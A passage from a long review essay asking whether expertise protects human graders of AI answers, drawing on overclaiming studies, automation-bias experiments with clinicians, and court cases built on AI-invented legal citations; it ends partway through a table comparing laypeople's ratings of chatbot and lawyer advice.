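The same three psychologists, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, tested this directly in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024). They combined the results of 17 studies and found that people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim to know invented terms in it. They also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and manipulated expertise in an experiment. The comparison and the experiment both supported this finding, although the psychologists describe the protection as "modest".

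A correlation between knowledge and overclaiming doesn't prove that knowledge protects anyone, because careful people may both learn more and claim less. An experiment can address that problem, but it can't give people years of experience in a field, so comparisons with people who have that experience also help.

Knowledge protected people most when they thought of themselves as experts, who are also the people most prone to overclaim. That makes raw comparisons between experts and novices hard to interpret, because people who know a lot tend to rate themselves highly. These invented figures show how often four groups claim to know an invented term:

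| | Low self-rating | High self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Little tested knowledge | 20% | 45% |
| Much tested knowledge | 18% | 33% |

In both columns, people with more knowledge claim fewer of the invented terms. But if 80% of the experts and only 20% of the novices rate themselves highly, the experts claim 30% of the invented terms and the novices 25%, so knowledge appears to do harm. If 50% of the experts and 30% of the novices rate themselves highly, the experts claim 25.5% and the novices 27.5%, so knowledge appears to help slightly. A study that sorted graders only by credentials could report either result, even though knowledge had the same effect in both cases.

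The 2024 results count against the strong version of the second view as it applies to invented terms. They may not conflict with the finding that football fans "remembered" teams missing from a list, because those teams were real and the fans knew them well. Knowledge can make a real thing seem familiar where it doesn't belong without making an invented thing seem familiar. A pharmacologist may therefore be well placed to reject an invented anticoagulant but still be reassured by an answer that gives a 40 mg dose of a real one.

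Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew a term, and that this went with less false familiarity. People who knew less were more likely to deliberate, and may have talked themselves into believing they knew a term. For example, "annualized credit" combines two familiar words, so someone who thinks about it for a minute can come up with a meaning.

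This complicates the third view, that time and checking matter more than knowledge. Extra time should help a grader who uses it to look the term up, but a novice who only thinks harder may talk themselves into accepting it. A reader who knows the field can often catch an invented term just by not recognising it, whereas in the Moses illusion the reader has to notice that a real name is in the wrong story.

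### Where the feeling comes from

If rating your own knowledge highly leads to overclaiming, introductory education could contribute to the problem. *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that such education leads people to overestimate their own knowledge. A first course in pharmacology should also improve a student's tested knowledge, so the net effect on overclaiming depends on whether self-rated or tested knowledge grows faster. The 2015 and 2024 results suggest that overclaiming would be worst in a student whose self-rated knowledge had risen a lot and whose tested knowledge had risen only a little. Developers who give generalists a short briefing before they grade specialist answers could produce graders like this.

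Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning published seven further studies in 2025, which the journal OBHDP (*Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*) summarises in *New article in OBHDP (March 19th, 2025)*. People were more likely to claim knowledge of invented finance terms, such as "reversed index", when these appeared among well-known terms, such as "bond" and "annuity", than when they appeared among obscure ones, such as "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". The researchers think people notice how many of the terms they know, conclude that they know the subject, and infer that they must know the invented term too.

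A chatbot's answer often provides this kind of setting. It may begin with material the reader knows, such as how clots form after an operation, and then use a term the model made up. By then, a general physician may feel they are following the subject well. The same term in a dense paragraph of unfamiliar pharmacology might make them stop.

Which terms are familiar depends on the reader, though. "Hurdle rate" is obscure to most people but routine for a financial analyst, so a passage that makes a layperson wary could reassure the analyst. The strong version could therefore be true, at least for answers dense with real technical vocabulary. However, the 2024 studies found that knowledge reduced overclaiming overall. Researchers would have to give experts and novices the same invented terms, surrounded by words only the experts know, to settle the question.

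### Confidence in wrong answers

A grader who recognizes the limits of their knowledge can look something up or pass the answer to someone else. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested whether experts recognize these limits better than nonexperts do. They asked both groups questions about climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and recorded how confident they were in each choice. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts.

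These findings are compatible because experts are right more often. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work, gives the same explanation. In an invented example, an expert gets 80% of the questions right, with an average confidence of 90% in the right answers and 80% in the wrong ones. That makes their overall confidence 88%, which is 8 points too high. A novice gets half right, with an average confidence of 76% in the right answers and 70% in the wrong ones, so their overall confidence is 73%, which is 23 points too high. The expert is much better calibrated overall, but is on average 10 points more confident in their wrong answers.

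Han and Dunning also measured resolution, which is how much the share of correct answers differs between levels of confidence. If people were right 95% of the time when they felt sure and 55% of the time when they felt unsure, their confidence would have high resolution. Resolution tended to be low for both experts and nonexperts. This makes it less effective for a developer to save money by asking for a second opinion only when the first grader is unsure. In Kücking and colleagues' wound study, more confident staff were somewhat more accurate than less confident staff, but this doesn't show that a given nurse could tell which of her own judgements were wrong.

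Experts may even lose their advantage in calibration on difficult questions. KevinMD (2024), a medical commentary site, describes a study in which experts and ordinary citizens answered questions about COVID-19. After accounting for question difficulty, the researchers found that the experts were more overconfident than the citizens, and concluded that "awareness of error appeared blunted by expertise". One suggested reason is that experts mostly see easy cases. The finding is relevant to graders of the best AI systems, who face unusually hard questions, but the account is second-hand and deserves less weight than Han and Dunning's results.

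Laypeople's confidence isn't a reliable guide either. *Trusting Our Own Knowledge*, from Heidelberg University, describes a climate change survey in which the public's confidence in telling true statements from false ones was only half as accurate as their knowledge would have allowed. About 200 scientists who answered the same questions were more certain of their knowledge.

### From claiming a term to accepting an answer

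Participants in the overclaiming experiments rated isolated terms, not answers or claims. For overclaiming to lead a grader to accept a wrong answer, the grader would have to believe that an invented term is real, take it as a sign that the answer is sound, and decide not to check.

There is a good argument that overclaiming matters for graders. When an expert doesn't recognise a term, that is useful evidence that the term is invented, and she loses that evidence when she overclaims. Suppose that each of 1,000 answers names a different drug, and that 100 of the drugs are invented. A pharmacologist recognises 95% of the real drugs and wrongly thinks she recognises 10% of the invented ones. Of the 135 names she doesn't recognise, 90, or two in three, are invented. A layperson who recognises 10% of the real drugs and thinks he recognises 5% of the invented ones is left with 905 unfamiliar names.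 Only 95 of those are invented, which is barely above the 10% among all the names.

The pharmacologist can therefore treat an unfamiliar name as a warning, while a layperson has to look up almost everything. But if a high opinion of herself led her to "recognise" 40 of the 100 invented drugs instead of 10, she would miss 30 more of them, even though she knew as much pharmacology as before.

A grader can also accept an invented term without overclaiming. Laypeople know that there are many drugs they have never heard of, and a specialist may assume that an unfamiliar one is new. Suppose graders claim to know invented terms 30% of the time, and accept 80% of answers when they claim to know the term and 60% when they don't. They would accept 66% of the answers overall. If training halved their overclaiming and changed nothing else, they would still accept 63%. Whether overclaiming is a serious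 problem for grading depends on the real gap between those two acceptance rates, which experiments on isolated terms can't measure.

They also can't show how graders use the rest of the answer, which might define the invented term in a way that exposes the error or makes the term seem more plausible. A grader with a search engine could also find in seconds that nobody else has used the term.

The closest evidence from AI advice seems at first to conflict with the findings on overclaiming. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, the people who rated their financial skills highest were the least willing to switch to a good recommendation. That looks like a strict threshold, whereas overclaiming looks like a lenient one. Both results would make sense if self-rated experts put more trust in their own sense of what they know. They would then reject advice that conflicts with a choice they have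 already made, and accept an unfamiliar term that feels as if it belongs. As graders, they would be too hard on answers that contradict them and too easy on answers that fit, rather than stricter or more lenient in general. This explanation is a guess based on two different tasks.

No published experiment seems to have measured people's overclaiming and then had them grade AI answers containing invented terms. Researchers could test graders' knowledge, ask for their self-ratings, and randomly give half of them an easy quiz to raise those ratings. All the graders would then judge pairs of answers that differ only in whether a key term is real or invented. If the easy quiz made graders accept more of the invented versions but not more of the real ones, feeling expert would have made them worse at telling the two apart. If it made them accept more of both, it would have made them more lenient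 overall.

### A meaningless phrase in scientific papers

Journals have accidentally run a similar test. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. In February 2025, Retraction Watch (2025) counted nearly two dozen articles that used the phrase or a close variant. Reviewers and editors at several journals had already let it through before a Russian chemist noticed it in one paper in 2022.

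Nobody is certain where the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspicious papers, pointed to a two-column article from 1959 in which "vegetative" sits directly opposite "electron microscopy". A computer reading straight across the page would join them. Readers of Retraction Watch suggested a translation error, because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot and many of the papers have Iranian authors. The AI Incident Database gives both as causes, one after the other, and mentions tests in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could reproduce the phrase. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce.

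There is only weak evidence that experts in the field read the phrase and thought they knew the technique. When Springer Nature retracted the paper that the chemist had noticed, it listed a compromised peer review process among its concerns, so perhaps no honest expert reviewed it. Other reviewers may have skimmed the methods section, or noticed the phrase and taken it for a slip in translation. That reading was fair for at least one paper, in which the publisher later corrected the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". Nobody can calculate how often reviewers caught the phrase, because there is no record of manuscripts they rejected for it.

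One editor's response is more revealing because he definitely saw the phrase. It had appeared in an Elsevier journal, in a 2024 paper partly about cellulose that bacteria make from date syrup. When Retraction Watch asked about it, Elsevier replied that the editor-in-chief was content with the wording as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov objected that bacterial cellulose isn't a vegetative structure. The editor may have been defending his journal, but he also thought about the words until they seemed to mean something, which is what Atir and colleagues suspect less knowledgeable people do with invented terms.

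The phrase is now easy to catch because an automated tool, the Problematic Paper Screener, searches 130 million articles every week for known signs of fraud, including this one. It does this without any knowledge of microscopes built into it, but someone had to recognise the phrase as nonsense before anyone could add it to the list.

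## Clinicians given wrong AI suggestions

In the overclaiming experiments, people had to decide for themselves whether a term was real. A diagnostic AI system gives a doctor an answer, and if it is wrong she has to trust her own judgement over the system's. Medicine has the most direct evidence on whether experience helps with this, because researchers can show junior and senior clinicians the same wrong suggestions.

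### Mammograms with planted errors

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The radiologists put each mammogram into a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that each group classified correctly:

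| Experience | Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Their average score of 45.5% is imprecise because there were only five of them, but the spread of their scores still gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 57%, compared with about 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group.

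All three groups rejected correct suggestions about equally often (20%, 19% and 18% of the time), so a stricter threshold for accepting suggestions doesn't explain the advantage. Experience therefore seems to have made clinicians better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, as the protection view predicts. But the protection was partial, since even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

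The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the differences in the table combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. For example, someone who would have scored 50% alone could have scored 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, and the wrong suggestions would account for only 30 of the 60 points between those scores. The inexperienced group may therefore have lost less than 60 points to wrong suggestions, but the experiment can't show how much less.

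Simulating the system let the researchers give everyone the same errors, but those errors may not resemble a real system's. A real one might fail mostly on unclear images, where radiologists are also unsure, or make mistakes that no radiologist would take seriously. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. A system can also mislead doctors badly when it is wrong and still help patients overall. The review describes a Swedish trial of a real system, with more than 100,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard double reading found 5.0.

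The opening run of ten correct suggestions probably increased the harm. A radiologist who knew nothing about the system's accuracy beforehand, and recognised all ten as correct, could reasonably have put the chance that the next one was correct at about 92% (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession). Without warning, accuracy then fell to 70% over the next 40 suggestions. All the radiologists saw the same first ten, so the run doesn't obviously explain why the groups differed. Graders could face a similar problem when a model that has answered well for weeks gets a dose wrong.

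They may also have checked less as they went on. The average time per mammogram fell during the experiment, though practice alone could explain that. Another mammography experiment provides better evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less at the cancers, as the third view predicts.

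### Eardrums, limbs and Barrett's oesophagus

Three studies from 2025 recorded people's diagnoses both before and after they saw the AI system's suggestion, so they can separate harm from help.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues showed 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Each photograph stayed on screen for 30 seconds, and participants chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with "AI" probabilities for each diagnosis that one of the researchers had made up. For three photographs, a wrong diagnosis had the highest probability.

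Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays from 21 arm and hand examinations showed anything abnormal. Participants saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced an AI system, then the system's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The system was a real one that had done well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

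Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists, four of whom they classed as experts, judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The AI system in this study was real too.

The table shows how often each group was right on the cases where the system was wrong, before and after seeing its suggestion. The last column gives the share of correct suggestions that people ended up rejecting. The figures for Barrett's oesophagus come from the published counts.

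| Study and group | Right before a wrong suggestion | Right after it | Change (points) | Correct suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman: students (73) | 35% | 17% | −18 | 17% |
| Hedman: up to 5 years' experience (78) | 40% | 24% | −16 | 19% |
| Hedman: 6–10 years (74) | 42% | 27% | −15 | 17% |
| Hedman: 11 years or more (34) | 56% | 36% | −20 | 13% |
| Rainey: students (54) | 59% | 49% | −10 | 43% |
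| Rainey: qualified (40) | 69% | 64% | −4 | 35% |
| Roser: non-experts (18) | 46% | 37% | −10 | 19% |
| Roser: experts (4) | 43% | 33% | −10 | 19% |

In the eardrum study, the most experienced physicians lost the most percentage points because they had more correct answers to lose, but they still finished with about twice the students' accuracy. Hedman and colleagues write that these physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", yet their accuracy fell from 56% to 36%. The claim seems to rest on the ratio of correct diagnoses that people abandoned after a wrong suggestion to those they kept. Across all participants, this was 174 to 148, or about 1.2. The most experienced physicians' ratio was 0.9, below the researchers' cut-off of 1, but they still abandoned about 47% of their correct diagnoses, compared with about 58% for the students, whose ratio was 1.4.

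Many of the correct answers that people abandoned may have been lucky guesses. If the most experienced physicians knew the diagnosis 34% of the time and otherwise guessed evenly among the three options, they would have been right 56% of the time (34% plus a third of the other 66%). After the wrong suggestions they were right 36% of the time, roughly as expected if those who knew the answer kept it and those who were guessing followed the AI. This model is crude and fits the students less well. It predicts that their accuracy would fall to about 3%, but it fell only to 17%. Still, knowledge may have protected people better than the number of abandoned answers suggests.

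In Rainey and colleagues' study, the qualified radiographers lost fewer points than the students and were less likely to say that the system's diagnosis had changed their minds (19.3% against 32.7%). But the qualified radiographers' final accuracy on the system's errors was measured on only 39 decisions, and none of the differences in accuracy between the two groups was statistically significant. The errors may also have been unusually easy to resist, because before seeing any feedback, the qualified radiographers were right on 69% of the cases the system got wrong but only about half of those it got right.

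In the Barrett's study, experts and non-experts showed no visible difference in over-reliance. When the system was wrong and the endoscopist had been right, experts switched to the wrong answer in 5 of 18 cases (28%) and non-experts in 15 of 52 (29%). When the system was right and the endoscopist had been wrong, experts kept their wrong answer in 41 of 57 cases (72%) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%). Roser and colleagues suggest that experts trusted their own judgement too much. Experts reported more confidence than non-experts, whether or not they were right. In later interviews, endoscopists often couldn't say why they had ignored the system, except that it "did not feel right".

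Four experts are too few to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for their 28% runs from about 13% to 51%, even if each decision is treated as independent. The two groups also weren't very different in experience. The experts had practised for 15 years on average and treated 33 cases, compared with ten years and 19 cases for the non-experts.

None of these studies gives much support to the strong version of the second view, that experts accept some errors more often than novices do. On cases the system got wrong, the Barrett's experts scored slightly below the non-experts after seeing its suggestions, but they had also scored slightly below them before. Wrong suggestions usually harmed experienced people less in these studies, at least as a share of what they had got right beforehand, although experience didn't predict radiologists' net gain from AI in Yu and colleagues' study.

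Doctors sometimes reject correct AI suggestions. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed chest X-rays to 231 physicians working in Turkish emergency departments, along with AI results that were always correct. The physicians initially missed a subtle collapsed lung in 339 readings, and in 128 of these (38%) they still didn't order a scan after the AI alert. The study can't measure harm from wrong suggestions, but it suggests that making doctors more sceptical of all AI suggestions could lead them to reject more correct ones.

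### Wrong advice in words

Written advice is closer to what graders read. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial in which some physicians received faulty advice from ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

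Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The group given errors also had a lower share of correct leading diagnoses, 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

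All of these physicians had medical degrees, AI training and other resources to check against, and the errors still made them perform worse, so medical knowledge gives incomplete protection. The main results don't separate senior from junior physicians, so they don't show whether more knowledge would help. As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may be help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors.

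*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and for each case an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The labels contained no medical information, so the gain probably came from knowing which answers to check more closely, which fits the third view. But the traffic light is also a cue, and if all the models missed the same error, a green light could reassure a physician who might otherwise have caught it.

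Citations can reassure people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians chose an answer, then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and then made a final choice. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

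In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. When physicians thought none of the passages supported the system's answer, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (35%).

Apparent support also made them more willing to accept correct advice. Among physicians who had started with a wrong answer, it raised the share who adopted the system's correct one from 34% to 77%. Counting rejection of the advice as the "yes" response, as in the earlier calculation from Berger and colleagues' data, gives:

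| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage supports the answer | 92% | 66% | 0.99 | −0.91 |
| At least one passage supports it | 35% | 23% | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The larger change is in the threshold for accepting an answer. Physicians who thought a citation supported the answer became much more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. They may also have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but with so few wrong answers, the estimates of this ability (d′) are very uncertain.

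Trusting the citations was reasonable on average. The system was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority of physicians found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. Chanda and colleagues recorded what physicians thought of the citations but did not vary the citations themselves, so physicians' confidence in their own answers could have affected how they judged the citations, rather than the reverse. A physician who already doubted her answer might have read a vague passage more generously.

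The result fits poorly with the third view because these physicians did some checking before making a final choice. They read the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, to see whether they supported the answer. But a passage can concern the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. For example, an accurate quotation of the usual dose from the enoxaparin label would make the 40 mg answer look well supported.

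Chanda and colleagues found that accuracy improved at every level of experience, but 48 decisions are too few to show whether senior physicians resisted wrong answers better. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* separates physicians by expertise. Lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved less experienced physicians' performance but not specialists', and biased output greatly reduced the gains. Specialists may have had less to gain because they already knew the likely diagnoses, or may have paid less attention to the lists.

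Few studies seem to have directly compared physicians and laypeople judging the same wrong medical answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the nearest research, which compares how the two groups respond to explanations from language models. Clinicians were more resilient and tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. This fits the view that expertise protects graders, although the resilience could also reflect a stricter threshold for accepting answers. The clinicians' advantage weakened when they saw the AI system's suggestion before forming a view, and explanations that came first produced particularly strong deference even among physicians.

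### From taking advice to grading answers

These studies mostly tested whether a wrong suggestion misleads clinicians, not which features of an answer make it convincing. Dratsch, Hedman, Qazi and their colleagues varied whether the suggestion was correct. The trial of warning labels varied a cue about reliability, but the cue wasn't part of the answer. In the Barrett's study, the system's overlay was sometimes steady and sometimes flickered, but the researchers observed this without controlling it. None of the studies varied fluent wording, technical terms or layout while keeping the error the same. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether experts and novices fall for different surface cues.

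Rainey and colleagues' heat map came closest to a surface cue, because it drew attention to parts of the image without giving a diagnosis. On X-rays that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after people saw the heat map, then rose to 72% after they saw the diagnosis. The fall was larger among students (63% to 51%) than among qualified radiographers (68% to 65%), which is a better fit for the view that expertise protects against surface cues than for the strong version of the view that it changes which cues fool people. But everyone saw the heat map first, so the study can't show how the diagnosis alone would have affected accuracy.

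The accuracy figures for images probably don't apply to written answers. Recognising a tumour is partly a perceptual skill, and a doctor who doubts the category an AI suggests can do little except look again. A written answer gives reasons that a pharmacologist can check, but those reasons can also persuade her. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

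The advantage of experience is more likely to carry over, though its size is uncertain. It was clear in the mammography experiment and less clear in the eardrum and limb studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. The Barrett's study is an exception, but it was very small.

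Graders have one advantage over these clinicians because their job is to look for faults. Hedman and colleagues didn't tell participants that they had made up the suggestions, and Chanda and colleagues' invitations didn't mention that some of the system's answers were wrong. But a grader usually reads the chatbot's answer before working out her own, and Columbia's clinicians deferred most when they worked in that order. This is another reason to have the pharmacologist enter her own dose first, though it would take more time.

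People are also more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to the review of medical education. A pharmacologist can compare an enoxaparin dose with the label in a minute, but she might need an hour to check a claim about how four drugs interact in a patient with a rare disease. Developers are more likely to need a specialist to grade the second answer, but she is also more likely to defer to the chatbot on it.

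## Lawyers and judges reading invented citations

People defer more to AI output when it is hard to verify, and a legal citation seems to make it easy to verify. *Kautter v. Kautter*, 286 Ga. 16 (2009), starts on page 16 of volume 286 of the Georgia Reports, where anyone can look it up. A lawyer's brief relied on *Johnson v. Johnson*, 285 Ga. 408 (2009), which looks just as easy to check, but Watkins (2025) wrote in *Shahid v. Esaam* that the Georgia Court of Appeals could not find the case.

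Lawyers have good reason to trust a complete citation. Before chatbots, inventing a case took some effort and could end a career, so readers could safely assume that a cited case existed. A language model can easily generate a complete citation to a case that doesn't exist. Because lawyers recognize a proper citation as a mark of quality in their profession, an invented one may mislead them more than it would a layperson.

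### A divorce order in Georgia

Nimat Shahid moved to Texas after she and her husband separated. He divorced her after giving notice through a published announcement instead of having the papers delivered to her. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The court denied her request in an order that relied on two of them.

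The husband's lawyer seems to have written that order. Judges in many state courts sign orders that lawyers draft for them, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains. The Court of Appeals made no finding about who added the two cases to the order.

Shahid pointed out the invented cases when she appealed. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were bogus. Seven of those cases didn't exist, and four were real but irrelevant to the argument. The court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allows. The judges suspected AI use but had no proof.

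One of the invented cases in the earlier response was a *Reynolds v. Reynolds* from 2008, and Shahid's appeal relied on a real case of the same name from 2015. A lawyer who vaguely remembered the real case might have found the invented one familiar, much as Moses seems to belong in the story of the Ark. The ruling doesn't record whether anyone did, and the invented case wasn't one of the two in the order.

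Legal knowledge could have exposed at least one invented case without a search. In *Johnson v. Johnson*, a court had supposedly awarded the winning party the cost of a divorce appeal under a Georgia statute. But the Court of Appeals had held more than 30 years earlier that the statute doesn't cover appeals, and the state's Supreme Court had repeated the point several times. A Georgia appeals lawyer who knew this would have doubted the citation immediately, as the protection view predicts. She would not have had this reason to doubt an invented case that stated the law correctly.

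### Copying an opponent's citations

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes a dispute between former partners over visits to a dog. The woman's lawyer wrote a letter citing two cases that don't exist, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, and one of them then appeared in a court filing. The man's lawyer replied without questioning it. A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, refused the visits and told the man's lawyer to write up the order. The draft cited both invented cases to support a ruling against the lawyer's own client, and the commissioner approved it.

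The man's lawyer had a strong incentive to look for faults in the other side's cases, but objected only after the woman's lawyer cited them again during the appeal. The woman's lawyer insisted that both cases were genuine and supplied further details, including two more references for *Twigg* and an exact date, 5 July 1984. These details made the citation look more complete, even though the case didn't exist.

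The appeals court let the order stand in March 2026 because the man's lawyer had objected too late. It also fined the woman's lawyer $5,000 and warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*.

The man's lawyer may not have believed the citations, though. The order was supposed to record what the commissioner had decided at the hearing, so the lawyer may have copied the case names without thinking about them.

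Similar orders have turned up elsewhere in Georgia. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that in June 2026 the Court of Appeals cancelled part of a ruling in a race discrimination dispute because the judge had signed a draft from the plaintiffs' lawyer that relied on at least one invented case. According to Reason, Georgia's Chief Justice told a prosecutor that an order denying a new trial cited at least five nonexistent cases, and that these had also appeared in her brief.

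In all three Georgia disputes, the invented cases supported the side the judge agreed with. A judge who already finds an argument convincing may be less likely to check its citations, just as peer reviewers found fewer errors in a trial report when its result was positive.

### Two withdrawn federal orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew decisions containing AI errors introduced by their own staff. In New Jersey, Judge Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research a securities case against the company CorMedix. The opinion in that case misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotes, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

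A defence lawyer reported the errors about three weeks after the opinion came out. The Washington Times (2025) reports him as saying that people had by then cited the opinion as precedent in other lawsuits. To catch these errors, a reader would have had to open the cited cases, look for the quotes and work out who had won, not just check that the cases existed.

In Mississippi, a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes, according to a letter from the judge, Wingate (2025). The order named people who weren't parties to the lawsuit and quoted phrases that weren't in the law. The state's lawyers pointed this out two days later, and Wingate replaced the order.

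The replacement order also cited a case that doesn't exist. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month. Wingate still made the order part of a later injunction. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the error came to light at oral argument. In October 2026 the court cancelled the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge.

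The original orders are weak evidence that a judge can be fooled, because both judges say staff published early drafts by mistake, before the usual review. The replacement order is stronger evidence, because Wingate's chambers knew the first version had contained serious errors and had good reason to check every citation in the second, but the second version cited the invented case anyway.

A reporter doesn't need to know much constitutional law to discover that a cited case doesn't exist, so the episode fits the view that checking matters more than knowledge. Wingate's remedy also fits this view, since a second clerk now reviews every draft and staff attach a printout of each cited case.

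An Oklahoma judge did his own research with ChatGPT and then wrote an order citing two cases that don't exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). He apparently accepted the citations, although it isn't clear how carefully he read them.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

A database of court cases involving AI hallucinations grew from 116 entries to 168 between 25 May and 3 July 2025, according to Willison (2025). By 2026 the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin had documented more than 1,600 incidents worldwide, CBS News reports.

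These figures count only the errors that somebody caught. If readers catch 80% of errors, 1,600 known incidents would mean about 400 missed ones, and if they catch 10%, 14,400. The rapid growth could mean that lawyers are filing more invented citations, that readers have become more suspicious, or both.

Even a complete list of invented citations wouldn't show how often a citation's form misleads readers. Some filings are never read closely, because the parties settle or the judge decides on other grounds. When a lawyer misses an invented case, they may have believed the citation, failed to check it, or even felt they knew the case, as people do with invented finance terms, and the rulings rarely record what anyone was thinking.

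The known cases aren't a fair sample either, since a party with a good lawyer and a reason to appeal is more likely to uncover a fake. There is also no count of real citations that lawyers wrongly suspected, because they can look those up and move on. The court cases therefore can't show how well lawyers tell real citations from invented ones, or whether they would do better than laypeople.

### Laypeople choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer

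Experiments can avoid these problems because the researchers know who wrote each answer and who read it. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT-4o and three lawyers 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. They then had 100 laypeople read nine answers from each source and rate, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

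| Experiment | People | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

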